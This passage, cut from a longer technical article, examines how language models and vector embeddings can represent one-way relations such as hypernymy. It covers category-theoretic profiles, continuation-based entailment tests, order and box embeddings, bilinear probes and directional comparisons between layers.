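whenever y lies on the way from x to z. Bradley and colleagues state this equation for all texts, which is slightly too strong. Bradley and Vigneaux (2025), in *The Magnitude of Categories of Texts Enriched by Language Models*, give the counterexample of "green", "green lantern" and "green salad". "Green" can continue as "green salad", but not by way of "green lantern", so the left side is 0 and the right side is not. The left side is never larger than the right, however, and an enriched category requires no more than that.

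These numbers shrink along a chain, as cosines can. But two positive arrows always combine into a positive arrow, while two high cosines guarantee very little about the third cosine. The guarantee for arrows would fail if we counted only those of at least 0.1, because two arrows of 0.2 would combine into one of 0.04.

Taking −ln π turns each probability π into a distance. "Red firetruck" is 3.9 from "red", and "red firetruck sped past" is a further 2.3 away, or 6.2 from "red". In the other direction, the distances are infinite. So the relational account is also a kind of geometry, but it lacks the symmetry that critics object to. *Directed Metric Structures arising in Large Language Models* (Gaubert and Vlassopoulos, 2024) develops this version and shows that the texts fit inside a many-dimensional polyhedron with all their one-way distances preserved.

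### A text's meaning as its profile

Bradley and colleagues propose that the meaning of a text x is all of its arrows, represented by the function that assigns to every text c the number π(c|x). They connect this to the philosophical view that an expression's meaning lies in its use.

Bradley and colleagues compare profile f with profile g by taking the ratio g(c)/f(c) for every text c, capping it at 1, and keeping the smallest value. (Texts with f(c) = 0 count as 1.) Let f be the profile of "red firetruck" and g the profile of "red". Every text that continues "red firetruck" is 0.02 times as probable starting from "red" as from "red firetruck", so the result is 0.02. In the opposite order, the text "red" itself has the value 1 in the profile of "red" and 0 in the profile of "red firetruck", so the result is 0. They prove that comparing profiles always gives back the original arrows with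 their directions reversed, as it does here.

A profile is a very long list of numbers, one for each text, and the cosine of two profiles is the same in either order. Bradley and colleagues preserve the direction of the relation by comparing the lists in a different way.

Unlike single texts, profiles can also be combined. Taking the smaller of two profiles' values at each text gives a version of "and", and taking the larger gives a version of "or". Bradley and colleagues suggest building a gender-neutral pronoun by combining the profiles of "he" and "she" with this "or".

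The critics' version of "implies" depends on context. Ignoring the probabilities, "red" implies "blue" in the context of "French flag" if every text that contains "French flag" and "red" also contains "blue". The idea is promising, but the definition is so strict that the phrase "the red in the French flag" is enough to break the implication. Adding the probabilities does not help, because the formula still gives 0 if a single such exception has a positive probability, and a language model gives almost every text some probability.

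### Building the arrows from a language model

The 2021 theory assumes the probabilities π without constructing them. Bradley and Vigneaux construct them from a language model by multiplying its next-token probabilities for each token that extends x to y. They count only continuations to the right, since these models generate text in that direction, and include an end-of-text marker and a maximum length.

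For a given prompt, the values of π form a probability distribution over the model's possible outputs, but not over all texts that begin with the prompt. Suppose a model can add at most one token to "red", choosing "firetruck" with probability 0.7, "idea" with 0.2 and the end marker with 0.1. The values for these three possible outputs add up to 1, while the values for all four texts add up to 2 because π(red|red) is 1. Bradley and Vigneaux prove that the values for the possible outputs always add up to 1.

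They also calculate the *magnitude* of the resulting space, a measure of its effective size. For a given prompt it is

number of possible outputs + Σ (1 − Σ pᵗ)

where the outer sum runs over the unfinished texts, the inner sum runs over the probabilities p of the next token, and t stretches all distances by the same factor. At t = 2, the example has magnitude 3 + (1 − 0.54) = 3.46. It would be 3 if the model always chose the same token and 3.67 if it chose at random. The rate of change at t = 1 is the total Shannon entropy of the model's next-token choices.

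Magnitude therefore summarises how uncertain a model is across all its prompts, but it does not help show whether the model treats robins as birds. The more useful result for the objection is that any model that writes one token at a time provides the arrows, with no added grammar or labels.

### Testing entailment with continuations

Liu, Trager and colleagues (2023), in *Meaning Representations from Trajectories in Autoregressive Models*, turned a similar idea into experiments. They represent a sentence u by a function M_u that gives every possible continuation t a score. The score is the geometric mean of the model's probabilities for the tokens of t after u, so that long continuations are not penalised for their length. The distance between two sentences is the average gap between their log scores:

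d(M_u, M_v) = average of |log M_u(t) − log M_v(t)|

Liu and colleagues sample 20 continuations from each sentence, of up to 20 tokens each, and average over all 40.

This distance is symmetric, and they first tested it on seven sets of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. With the model Falcon-7B, the rank correlation with the ratings averaged 65.7, where 100 is perfect. The best of four simpler ways of getting similarity scores from the same model averaged 47.5, and a model trained specifically to compare sentences scored 76.3.

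To get a direction, they combine two meanings by taking the smaller score for each continuation, as in the "and" above. If M_v is contained in M_u, the combination equals M_v. Real scores never fit perfectly, so the *entailment test* measures which of the two meanings is closer to the combination. If it is M_v, they take u to entail v.

Take u = "Cody, the neighbor's dog, is barking" and v = "A dog is barking", with invented scores for three continuations:

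| Continuation | After u | After v | Smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| first | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| second | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| third | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The combination is at distance 0.14 from v and 0.54 from u, so the test correctly says that u entails v.

Where u has the higher score, the combination differs only from M_u, and where v has the higher score, it differs only from M_v. Subtracting one distance from the other therefore leaves the average of log M_u(t) − log M_v(t). The test thus classifies a sentence as more specific if it makes the sampled continuations more probable on average than the other does.

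Liu and colleagues tried it on sentence pairs from the Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset in which people had judged that one sentence entails the other. The task was to identify which sentence entailed the other. Falcon-7B beat guessing by 15.7% and the better of two simple likelihood comparisons by 9.3%. LLaMA-13B was right 63.6% of the time, and other distance measures raised this to as much as 65.9%.

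For single words, the critics treat a word's meaning as a function that takes the text before and after a gap and scores the passage with the word in the gap. Using up to 100 paragraphs containing each word, they applied the same kind of test to 166 pairs from WordNet, a database of English words arranged by hypernymy. The pairs come from 14 chains, such as puppy, dog, canine, carnivore, predator, animal, organism. The test found the right direction in roughly 63% to 68% of pairs, depending on the model, which is 12.7 to 18.1 percentage points above chance. The predictions were almost always transitive, although each pair was tested separately.

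These results show that a model's outputs carry some information about direction that cosine similarity cannot express. But the transitivity is weaker evidence than it seems. If the test used the same passages for every word, each word would have one average score, and a ranking by a single number is always transitive. The passages vary from pair to pair, so exceptions are possible, but probably not many.

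Word frequency could also explain some of the results. If inserting a common word makes a passage more probable, "person" could score higher than "neurosurgeon" without the model treating one as a kind of the other. Frequency should predict the wrong order for "chair" and "instrumentality", because the more general word is rarer, so comparing the results with a frequency-only test would be informative. Liu and colleagues compare their WordNet results only with chance. Pairs from the same chain also share words, so the 166 pairs amount to fewer than 166 independent trials.

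Finally, the test needs pairs already known to be related, because it would return a direction even for an unrelated pair such as robin and fish. In the toy example, cosine could pick out the related pairs but not their direction.

### Words and paraphrases

In the category of texts, "robin" and "bird" have no arrow between them, since neither contains the other. *Transparent Semantic Spaces* (Fabregat-Hernández, Palanca and Botti, 2025) instead compares words by their profiles. The score p(a‖b) for words a and b is the smallest value, capped at 1, of p(g|a)/p(g|b) over all expressions g in a text. The researchers interpret it as the likelihood that the two words are interchangeable, and it can change when a and b are swapped.

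Taken literally, however, the formula gives 0 for any two different words, because one of the expressions g is b itself, and the probability that a continues as b is 0. This follows from the earlier result that comparing profiles only recovers the original arrows, since there is no arrow between the two words. To be informative, the comparison has to use contexts with a gap that either word could fill, as Liu and colleagues do.

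Fabregat-Hernández and colleagues also argue that the word-vector methods GloVe and Word2Vec are equivalent to metric multidimensional scaling, which arranges points so that the distances between them match a given table of values. If so, word vectors represent relations that exist in the text before any geometry is applied. They must also lose any one-way relations in the table, because the distance between two points is the same in both directions.

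Paraphrase causes the reverse problem. Mahadevan (2025), in *A Rose by Any Other Name Would Smell as Sweet*, points out that "Charles Darwin wrote" and "Charles Darwin is the author of" should lead to the same next words, but language models usually give those words different probabilities after each phrase. A category built from those probabilities treats the two phrases as different objects. In Bradley and colleagues' version, no two texts can have the same meaning, because each text's profile has the value 1 at the text itself and no other text's profile has the value 1 there.

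Sameness of meaning is symmetric and transitive, so it needs a symmetric relation. One-way arrows express synonyms as poorly as similarity expresses hierarchies. Mahadevan's remedy comes from homotopy theory, the part of topology that treats a coffee cup and a doughnut as the same shape. It adds "weak equivalences", which let two objects count as the same without being identical.

Shani reaches a similar conclusion about category theory in general, which supports composition and analogy directly but needs extra machinery for similarity, grounding and learning. In a test of how well different procedures reproduce the way people group everyday items, clustering by distance had an accuracy of 0.607. The category-theoretic procedure, which groups items only by their pattern of links in a knowledge graph, had an accuracy of 0.249. Shani warns against treating these scores as a ranking because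 the procedures use different data, but the scores suggest that a pattern of relations is not always enough to recover a concept.

### What the approach costs

An arrow from one text to another represents a possible continuation, not an "is a kind of" relation. The text "A robin" can continue as "A robin is a bird" or, with a lower probability, as "A robin is a fish". The fact that robins are birds appears as a difference between these two probabilities, and a researcher still has to know which sentences to compare.

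Liu and colleagues discuss this gap. If u entails v, everything that follows from v also follows from u. So if continuations were always consequences, every continuation of v would also be a continuation of u, and the entailment test would be justified. But "The dog's name is Spot" is a natural continuation of "A dog is barking" that does not follow from it, and it conflicts with the sentence about Cody. Liu and colleagues reply that consequences are common enough among continuations for the test to be right more often than not. An accuracy of about 65% is consistent with that, but it also means the test is wrong about 35% of the time.

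The direction also depends on the kind of text. The more specific of two sentences should have the larger meaning, but for words it should be the more general one, because we can usually replace "The dog is barking" with "The animal is barking". Liu and colleagues note that general statements reverse this. In "Any dog is an animal", we can replace "dog" with "German Shepherd" but not with a more general word. They infer from their results that uses like "The dog is barking" are more common. So containment between profiles provides an order, but we need an argument about how people use words to determine which end is more general.

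The sums and minimums over all texts also can't be computed exactly, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ continuations of 20 tokens. Sampling works tolerably for averages, and Liu and colleagues find that 10 to 20 continuations give most of the benefit. It works badly for the smallest ratio over all texts, since a sample can easily miss the text where that ratio occurs. Even the averages take a lot of computation, because each comparison needs new continuations, though Liu and colleagues reply that the work is easy to run in parallel. They also tried reusing a fixed set of continuations for every comparison, but on one set of sentence pairs the correlation with human ratings fell from 74.7 to 49.4 with 20 continuations and to 53.3 with 40.

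The most important limitation of these profiles, for a comparison with probes, SVCCA and CKA, is that they describe only a model's outputs. Two networks that give every text the same probabilities have the same category of texts, however different their layers are. Liu and colleagues regard this as an advantage, since the method works on any model that writes one token at a time. They take their results as evidence of rich semantic structure inside the models, even where the activations do not show it explicitly. But the results cannot show where that structure is or what form it takes. Bradley and colleagues suggest looking for categorical structure within trained networks, and other researchers have since searched activations for concept lattices, which are partial orders of concepts and their shared features.

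## First reply: geometry is more than distance

The proofs against similarity assume a score that depends only on two vectors and is the same in either order. Vector spaces also have coordinates, directions, lengths and regions that can lie inside one another, and each of these can be used to test whether x is a kind of y. To match "is a kind of", a test must be asymmetric and transitive. It must also leave some pairs unordered, because a robin is neither more general nor more specific than a fish.

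### Ranking along one direction

The simplest test takes a weight vector w and counts x as a kind of y if w·x > w·y. Because "greater than" is asymmetric and transitive on numbers, this relation is too, for any w and any vectors.

However, this rule cannot represent a branching hierarchy. With the weights (1, 1, 1, 1) from the mirror-image example, robin scores 3 and fish 2, so the rule makes a robin a kind of fish. Other weights don't help, because the rule leaves two concepts unrelated only when their scores are equal. Fish would have to tie with both robin and bird, so robin would tie with bird and no longer count as a kind of bird.

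Requiring x's score to exceed y's by more than 1 helps a little. With w = (0, 1.5, 1.5, 2), the scores are 0 for animal, 1.5 for bird, 2 for fish and 3 for robin, and the rule gives exactly the four correct relations. But if we add salmon, a kind of fish, it must score above 3. That is also more than 1 above bird, so the rule wrongly makes salmon a kind of bird. No other weights avoid this kind of error, for a reason that also affects some trained probes, as shown below.

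A fixed step, like the one from "king" to "queen", does worse. Suppose adding the vector r to a concept gives every broader concept it belongs to. Then robin + r = bird and bird + r = animal, so robin + 2r = animal. But a robin is also an animal, so robin + r = animal. That makes r zero and puts all three concepts at the same point. *Rot-Pro* (2021) makes this argument against TransE, which represents each relation in a database of facts as a step, and a similar one against RotatE, which uses rotations. Its remedy is a projection, an operation that has the same effect applied twice as once, so that different vectors can share one projected vector. Sharing a projection is transitive but also symmetric, so by itself it would also make a bird a kind of robin.

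### Comparing every coordinate

Vendrov, Kiros and colleagues (2015), in *Order-Embeddings of Images and Language*, compare vectors one coordinate at a time. Their vectors have no negative coordinates, and x is a kind of y if

xᵢ ≥ yᵢ for every coordinate i

Larger numbers mean a more specific concept, so the origin is the most general concept. In the toy table, robin is at least as large as bird in every column, and bird is at least as large as animal. Robin and fish are unrelated because robin is larger under "feathers" and "red breast", and fish is larger under "gills". Each coordinate ranks the concepts, and one concept falls under another only if no coordinate ranks them the opposite way. The hierarchy can branch because two coordinates can rank the same pair in opposite orders.

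Real data rarely fit such a rule exactly, so the method trains the vectors with a penalty for breaking it:

E(x, y) = ‖max(0, y − x)‖²

The maximum applies to each coordinate separately. E is zero exactly when x is a kind of y, and for vectors of zeros and ones it counts the features of y that x lacks:

| x ↓, y → | animal | bird | robin | fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **animal** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
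| **bird** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **robin** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **fish** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Training pushes E towards zero for true pairs and above a margin for false ones.

Vendrov and colleagues tested this on 82,192 WordNet concepts. They listed all 838,073 pairs in which one concept is a kind of the other, directly or through intermediate concepts, and held back 4,000 for testing. They made false pairs by replacing one concept in a true pair with a random one. They represented each concept with 50 coordinates.

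| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Cosine in place of the penalty | 84.2 |
| Bilinear score in place of the penalty | 86.3 |
| word2gauss, which represents each concept as a probability distribution | 86.6 |
| Chaining the known pairs, without learning | 88.2 |
| Order embeddings | 90.6 |

Cosine's 84.2% is surprisingly high for a score that can't distinguish robin–bird from bird–robin. This is probably because the false pairs use random concepts, which are usually unrelated, and almost never reverse a true pair, so the test mostly measures relatedness. Order embeddings also beat simple chaining by only 2.4 points.

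In a second test, which matched pictures with captions, Vendrov and colleagues scaled all vectors to length 1. They note that no two points can then be exactly ordered. If x is at least as large as y in every coordinate and the two differ, x must be longer. Order embeddings ranked a correct caption first for 46.7% of pictures, against 45.4% for cosine, so the one-way penalty gave a small advantage.

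A softened version of the test keeps the guarantee about chains. *A Differentiable Bayesian Relaxation for Latent Partial-Order Inference* (2026) takes a smooth version of the smallest gap between x and y over all coordinates and turns it into a score s between 0 and 1. Its proof shows that log-odds at least add up along a chain:

logit s(x, z) ≥ logit s(x, y) + logit s(y, z)

If robin–bird and bird–animal both score 0.7, robin–animal must score at least 0.84. Two cosines of 0.7 guarantee almost nothing about the third.

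The same paper uses this method to infer who took precedence over whom among 45 people, from 68 ordered lists of witnesses to charters of William II and Henry I of England. With three coordinates, the best version of the model scored 956.5 on a measure of predictive fit where lower is better. Models that put everyone in a single ranking, or mixed two or three such rankings, scored 1588.6 or higher. The inferred order broadly matched the witnesses' recorded titles, which the model had not seen.

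### Why every finite hierarchy fits

With enough coordinates, this test can reproduce any finite partial order. Each concept c gets its own coordinate, which is 1 for x if x is a kind of c and 0 otherwise. If x is at least as large as y in every coordinate, then x is a kind of everything that y is a kind of, including y itself. Conversely, if x is a kind of y, then by transitivity x is a kind of everything that y is a kind of, so x is at least as large as y in every coordinate.

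If we read "feathers" in the toy table as "is a bird", "red breast" as "is a robin" and "gills" as "is a fish", each row lists everything that its concept is a kind of. Category theory identifies a concept by its list of arrows, and each row is such a list written as a vector. So for finite hierarchies, defining a concept by its relations and placing it at a point record the same facts.

*The order dimension of divisibility* (2020) defines the *order dimension* of a countable order as the smallest number of coordinates needed to represent it. *The Dimension of Divisibility Orders and Multiset Posets* (2022) points out that every finite partial order has an order dimension, since one coordinate per element is always enough. Often an order needs far fewer coordinates than it has elements.

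The toy order needs two coordinates. To get the first, we walk down the tree from animal, finishing each branch before starting the next, and number the concepts as we reach them: animal 0, bird 1, robin 2, fish 3. To get the second, we repeat the walk with the branches in the opposite order: animal 0, fish 1, bird 2, robin 3. This puts bird at (1, 2), robin at (2, 3) and fish at (3, 1). Robin is below bird in the tree and is larger in both coordinates. Robin and fish are on separate branches, and each is larger in one coordinate. Two coordinates are enough for any tree, because both walks reach a concept before anything beneath it, and the second walk reverses the order of separate branches.

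Other orders need many more. Take several kinds of bird, such as robin and wren, together with categories such as "bird other than a robin" and "bird other than a wren". Robin and "bird other than a robin" are unrelated, so some coordinate must be smaller for robin. That coordinate can't also be smaller for wren than for "bird other than a wren". A robin is a bird other than a wren, and a wren is a bird other than a robin, so we would have

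robin ≥ "other than a wren" > wren ≥ "other than a robin" > robin

which is impossible. Each kind of bird therefore needs its own coordinate, or half as many coordinates as there are concepts. Toshio Hiraguchi proved in 1951 that this is the worst case for four or more elements. For the 82,192 WordNet concepts, his bound is 41,096 coordinates. Vendrov and colleagues used 50, so they were relying on WordNet being much simpler than the worst case, or on some errors being acceptable.

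### Using length

The inner product is symmetric, but dividing it by only one of the two squared lengths gives a score that depends on order. Robin·bird is 2. Dividing by bird's squared length, 2, gives 1, and dividing by robin's, 3, gives 2/3. For vectors of zeros and ones, this is Tversky's ratio, which recovered the toy hierarchy at a threshold of 1. The same test for any vectors is

x is a kind of y if x·y ≥ ‖y‖²

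This test uses only numbers from the Gram matrix, which is symmetric. The earlier proof does not apply because it covers only tests that look at one entry, the score for the pair, and this test compares that entry with the score of y with itself. Cosine similarity loses the information needed for this comparison because it divides by the lengths of both vectors.

For vectors in general, it is still true that two different vectors can't each be a kind of the other. If x·y is at least ‖y‖² and also at least ‖x‖², then ‖x − y‖² = ‖x‖² − 2x·y + ‖y‖² cannot be positive, so x and y are the same. But the test is no longer transitive: (0, 2) is a kind of (1, 1), and (1, 1) is a kind of (1, 0), but (0, 2) is not a kind of (1, 0), because their inner product is 0, which is less than ‖(1, 0)‖² = 1.

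After centring, bird·animal is −0.125 and animal's squared length is 0.375, so the vectors also no longer represent a bird as a kind of animal. Centring preserves coordinate comparisons and rankings along one direction because it shifts both sides equally.

### Cones, boxes and half-spaces

An order-embedding vector also defines a region, which contains every point at least as large as the vector in all coordinates. The region for robin lies inside the region for bird. Two different regions can't each contain the other, and if A lies inside B and B lies inside C, then A lies inside C. Because containment has these properties whatever the shape of the regions, other shapes can also represent this kind of hierarchy.

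Ganea, Bécigneul and Hofmann (2018), in *Hyperbolic Entailment Cones for Learning Hierarchical Embeddings*, object that the regions of order embeddings overlap heavily, which crowds the points of a wide, deep hierarchy together. Two coordinates can hold any tree, but if the space is bounded, the concepts must sit closer and closer together as the tree grows. Ganea and colleagues instead use hyperbolic space, where the volume of a ball grows exponentially with its radius, much as the number of concepts in a branching tree grows with depth.

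Hyperbolic distance is still symmetric, and an earlier hyperbolic method needed an extra score, based on distance from the centre, to tell general concepts from specific ones. Ganea and colleagues give each point a cone that opens away from the centre. They set the cone's width so that if a point lies inside another point's cone, the first point's whole cone does too, which makes containment transitive. *Hyperbolic Disk Embeddings for Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2019) uses disks and proves that the leading earlier methods are special cases of its framework.

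Boxes can represent that nothing is both a robin and a fish, because the two concepts can have boxes that don't overlap. Order embeddings leave these concepts unrelated, but their regions still overlap, since the point (1, 1, 1, 1) lies in both. Vilnis, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistic Embedding of Knowledge Graphs with Box Lattice Measures*, show that this is a problem for an earlier method that turned order embeddings into probabilities, because knowing that something was a plant could never make it less likely to be a dog.

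Vilnis and colleagues store two vectors per concept, the lower and upper corners of a box, and use volumes as probabilities. In one dimension, let animal be the interval from 0 to 1, bird from 0 to 0.5, robin from 0 to 0.2 and fish from 0.6 to 1. All of robin's interval lies in bird's, so a robin is a bird with probability 1. Only 40% of bird's interval lies in robin's, so a bird is a robin with probability 0.4. Fish's interval doesn't overlap robin's, so a fish is a robin with probability 0. A limitation is that the complement of a box is usually not a box, so there may be no box for "not a bird". *Graph Neural Network based Hierarchy-Aware Embeddings of Knowledge Graphs* (2026) uses boxes to represent "subclass of" in data about yeast.

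These methods train vectors to hold a hierarchy. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, instead derive regions from a network's existing activations with a sparse autoencoder. This model re-expresses each activation vector through many units, only a few of which are active at once. In the basic design, each unit has a direction and a threshold, which define a flat boundary, and the unit is active for all inputs on one side of it. A group of units picks out the inputs that activate all of them, and adding a unit can shrink that set but never enlarge it. These sets, ordered by inclusion, form a concept lattice.

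Zhang and colleagues prove that a finite group of these units can pick out a concept exactly only if no other input lies within the concept's convex hull, the smallest convex region containing its examples. If a bat's vector lay on the straight line between a robin's and an owl's, any group of units that included both birds would also include the bat. The lattice also represents the hierarchy of the network's activation regions, which need not match a human taxonomy.

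### Bilinear probes

A bilinear probe scores an ordered pair by x·Wy, where W is a learned matrix. Every square matrix is the sum of a symmetric and an antisymmetric part:

S = (W + Wᵀ)/2 and A = (W − Wᵀ)/2

Swapping x and y leaves x·Sy unchanged and reverses the sign of x·Ay. The two orders therefore differ by 2x·Ay, so the dependence on order comes entirely from A.

For the toy vectors, one suitable W has the rows (0, −1, −1, −1), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1). Its score is exactly −E, so it is 0 for the four correct pairs and −1 or −2 for every other pair of distinct concepts. For these vectors, the two parts of the score are

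x·Sy = −½‖x − y‖²
x·Ay = ½(w·x − w·y), with w = (1, 1, 1, 1)

The symmetric part is distance, and the antisymmetric part is the ranking that, used alone, would class a robin as a kind of fish. Neither recovers the hierarchy by itself, but together they do, because distance rules out pairs that are too far apart and the ranking supplies the direction.

However, a bilinear score need not be transitive. In two dimensions, let x·Ay = x₁y₂ − x₂y₁, and place robin, bird and animal at 0°, 120° and 240° on the unit circle. The score is positive from robin to bird and from bird to animal, but negative from robin to animal.

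If W is diagonal, A is zero, so the probe can only represent symmetric relations. DistMult, a popular method for predicting missing facts in databases, has this form. *Complex Embeddings for Simple Link Prediction* (Trouillon, Welbl and colleagues, 2016) keeps the diagonal form but uses complex numbers, taking the conjugate of one of the two vectors. The real parts of the relation's weights give the symmetric part of the score, and the imaginary parts the antisymmetric part. In a test with 30 invented entities, DistMult predicted only the symmetric relation correctly. An unrestricted W can represent both kinds, but it has many more parameters and quickly overfitted as the vectors grew longer.

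A follow-up paper, *On Inductive Abilities of Latent Factor Models for Relational Learning* (Trouillon, Gaussier and colleagues, 2017), tested whether such methods learn transitivity from examples. The researchers invented relations among 50 entities and trained on 80% of the facts. When each relation was learned separately, nearly all the methods handled transitive relations perfectly. The exceptions were DistMult, on relations that were not symmetric, and a method that cannot score unseen pairs. They then trained each method on five relations together, with only 10% of the facts, and the best methods fell about 10 points of average precision short of logical deduction. The relations were independent of one another, unlike those in real databases, so these percentages don't transfer directly. These methods also learn the entity vectors along with W, whereas a probe has to take a network's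 vectors as they are, so its chances of following chains depend on those vectors.

*From Knowledge Graph Embedding to Ontology Embedding?* (2018) shows that bilinear methods can fit any database of facts but are severely limited in representing sets of rules of the form "if R holds between two things, so does S".

### Probes on concatenated vectors

An easier way to build a probe for pairs is to join the two vectors end to end and train a linear classifier on the result. Roller and Erk (2016), in *Relations such as Hypernymy*, write out why this fails. The weights split into a part a for the first vector and a part b for the second, so the score is

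a·x + b·y

No term depends on x and y together, so swapping the second words between two pairs leaves the sum of their scores unchanged. If the probe puts cat–animal and sofa–furniture above its threshold, it must also put at least one of cat–furniture and sofa–animal above it.

Probes trained on the difference x − y have the same flaw, because they are the special case b = −a. The ranking with a minimum gap failed for the same reason. If it accepts robin–bird and salmon–fish, it must also accept robin–fish or salmon–bird.

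Such a probe can learn only which words are typical specific terms and which are typical general ones. According to Roller and Erk, Omer Levy and colleagues found in 2015 that these classifiers predict that "cat" entails "animal" because "animal" is usually entailed, and so also predict that "sofa" entails "animal". *Hypernyms under Siege* (2016) suggests that the probes may learn which regions of the space hold typical general words, rather than memorising individual words.

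Roller and Erk looked for the contexts most similar to the classifier's weights for the general word. Many were well-known signs that a word names a category, like "animals such as…" and "including". So the probe had learned something about language that can be useful, but not whether one particular word is a kind of another. To capture that, their own model added the similarity of the two words and a measure of inclusion.

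### Where the relation is

Each of these tests reads an answer out of the vectors. The mirror image −X, which SVCCA and CKA score as identical to X, affects these readouts differently:

| Readout: x is a kind of y if | One-way | Chains | Branches | Effect of replacing X with −X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w·x > w·y | Always | Always | Only ties | Reverses the relation |
| xᵢ ≥ yᵢ for every i | Always | Always | Yes | Reverses the relation |
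| x·y ≥ ‖y‖² | Always | Not always | Yes | None |
| x·Wy > t | Depends on W | Depends on W and the vectors | Yes | None |
| a·x + b·y > t | Depends on a and b | Depends on a, b and the vectors | Partly | Reverses the sign of the score |

In the first two rows, X and −X hold the same hierarchy if the readout may flip its sign, so direction depends on the readout as well as the vectors. But direction matters once the readout is fixed. When Vendrov and colleagues trained their picture model with pictures above captions instead of below them, the share of pictures for which it ranked a correct caption first fell from 46.7% to 11.2%.

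A critic can answer that the relation is now in W or w, not in the similarity of the vectors. This is a serious objection for bilinear probes. The four toy vectors are linearly independent, so for any table of scores there is a W that produces it. The 12 ordered pairs of distinct concepts allow 4,096 possible relations, including one in which an animal is a kind of robin. A bilinear probe can fit all of them, so the existence of a suitable W is no evidence about the vectors.

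The CLIP model places pictures and texts in one space and compares them by cosine. In *Is CLIP ideal?*, Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) prove that, on their definitions, no such space can correctly represent basic content and also which property belongs to which object, where objects are, or negation. Their remedy keeps CLIP's vectors for the parts of the picture and the individual tokens of the text, and trains a small network on the table of cosines between them. The vectors supplied the information, but getting the right answer from it took a trained readout rather than cosine alone.

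How much the critic's reply matters depends on whether the vectors or the readout was fixed first. In order embeddings the readout is a fixed formula, so everything learned about robins is in the vectors. But the method trained those vectors for that formula, and nobody trains a language model's activations that way. A probe instead trains a readout, W, on fixed vectors. The useful test is whether W works for concepts that played no part in its training. W is the same for every pair, so it contains no facts about an unseen concept, and any success must depend on information in the vectors. The test pairs also have to include reversed pairs and mismatches such as sofa–animal, or the probe could succeed by recognising typical general words.

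The "cannot express" objection is right about symmetric scores. No cosine or distance between two concepts, taken by itself, can give the direction of "is a kind of", and neither can the whole-representation scores of SVCCA and CKA. But vector spaces can represent such relations, since every finite partial order can be embedded in one. The weaker complaint that a bilinear probe doesn't guarantee transitivity is also correct, because it can fit a cycle as well as a hierarchy. This is useful to an experimenter. If a bilinear probe's answers are transitive for unseen concepts, that is evidence about the network, whereas comparing coordinates would give transitive answers for any vectors.

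## Comparing two representations in one direction at a time

One layer may contain all the information in another layer and more. SVCCA and CKA give the pair a single score that is the same whichever layer comes first, so the score does not indicate which layer contains the other's information. The objection about direction therefore applies to whole representations as well as to concepts such as robin and bird.

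### When one layer contains another

In the four photographs used earlier to compare SVCCA and CKA, x₁ separates birds from fish and x₂ separates bright from dim. Suppose three layers respond to these photographs. Layer X = [x₁, x₂] has a unit for each pattern, Y = [x₁] has only the animal unit, and Z = [x₂] has only the light unit.

Call Y *linearly computable* from X if every unit of Y is a weighted sum of units of X, so that Y = XA for some matrix A. This relation is:

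- reflexive, because X = XI, where I is the identity matrix;
- transitive, because if Y = XA and W = YB, then W = X(AB);
- not symmetric, because Y is the first column of X, but weighted sums of Y's one unit only give multiples of x₁, and x₂ is not one of them.

The relation "can be computed from" is a *preorder*, meaning that it is reflexive and transitive. It isn't quite a partial order, because a layer and a rotated copy of it can each be computed from the other. If we treat layers that can be computed from each other as the same, the relation becomes a partial order, namely the containment of one subspace in another.

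Linear regression turns this yes-or-no relation into a matter of degree. With A chosen to make the error as small as possible,

R²(X → Y) = 1 − ‖Y − XA‖² / ‖Y‖²

is the share of Y's variance that X accounts for. X reproduces Y exactly, so R² is 1. Y reproduces x₁ but nothing of x₂, which is half the variance of X, so R² is 0.5 in that direction.

| Pair | R², first predicts second | R², second predicts first | Mean CCA | CKA |
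|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, Y | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.71 |
| X, Z | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Y, Z | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Mean CCA gives a perfect score to Y and X, and to X and Z, even though Y and Z have nothing in common. A perfect score therefore can't mean that two representations are the same, because then Y and Z would also be the same. If no unit is redundant, mean CCA reaches 1 exactly when one layer's subspace lies inside the other's. The score doesn't show which subspace is inside, but here the layers' widths do, since the narrower layer must be the one inside.

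If Y = XA, a linear probe with weights w on Y gives the same output as a probe with weights Aw on X. Every linear probe that works on Y therefore has an equivalent on X. The reverse is not true, since a probe for brightness works on X but not on Y.

However, the guarantee about chains holds only for exact containment. A high R² is directional, but it carries through a chain no more reliably than a high cosine does. Suppose X′ = [x₁, 10·x₂], the layer that responds ten times as strongly to light. Z predicts X′ with an R² of 0.99, and X′ predicts Y with an R² of 1, but Z predicts Y with an R² of 0 because Y depends entirely on the 1% of the variance in X′ that Z doesn't predict.

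### Turning the scores into distances

Williams, Kunz and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, treat the asymmetry of R² as a drawback. They wanted to study thousands of networks at once, and tools such as clustering work best with true distances, which are symmetric and obey the triangle inequality. CKA is symmetric, but the obvious way to turn it into a distance, 1 − CKA, violates the triangle inequality for the three layers above. Y is 0.29 from X and X is 0.29 from Z, but Y is 1 from Z, which is more than the sum of the other two distances.

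The remedy is to take the arccosine. CKA is the cosine of the angle between two centred Gram matrices, so arccos(CKA) is the angle itself, and the three angles are 45°, 45° and 90°. Angles always obey the triangle inequality. The supplement to *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* proves it for any three vectors a, b and c of length 1. Suppose a is at angle α from b, and c is at angle β from b. Then

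a = b cos α + u sin α
c = b cos β + v sin β

where u and v have length 1 and are at right angles to b. Multiplying out gives

a·c = cos α cos β + (u·v) sin α sin β

Since u·v is at least −1, this is at least cos(α + β), so the angle between a and c is at most α + β. *Neural Networks as Paths through the Space of Representations* (2022) calls this angle Angular CKA.

The problem also occurs in real data. Williams and colleagues compared 48 regions of the mouse brain by their responses to a film clip, using one minus an average correlation as the dissimilarity. Of the 1,128 pairs of regions, 17 broke the triangle inequality, as did 10,128 of 100,000 randomly sampled pairs from a collection of image networks. Grouping the brain regions by the corrected distance gave a noticeably different tree from grouping them by the uncorrected distance.

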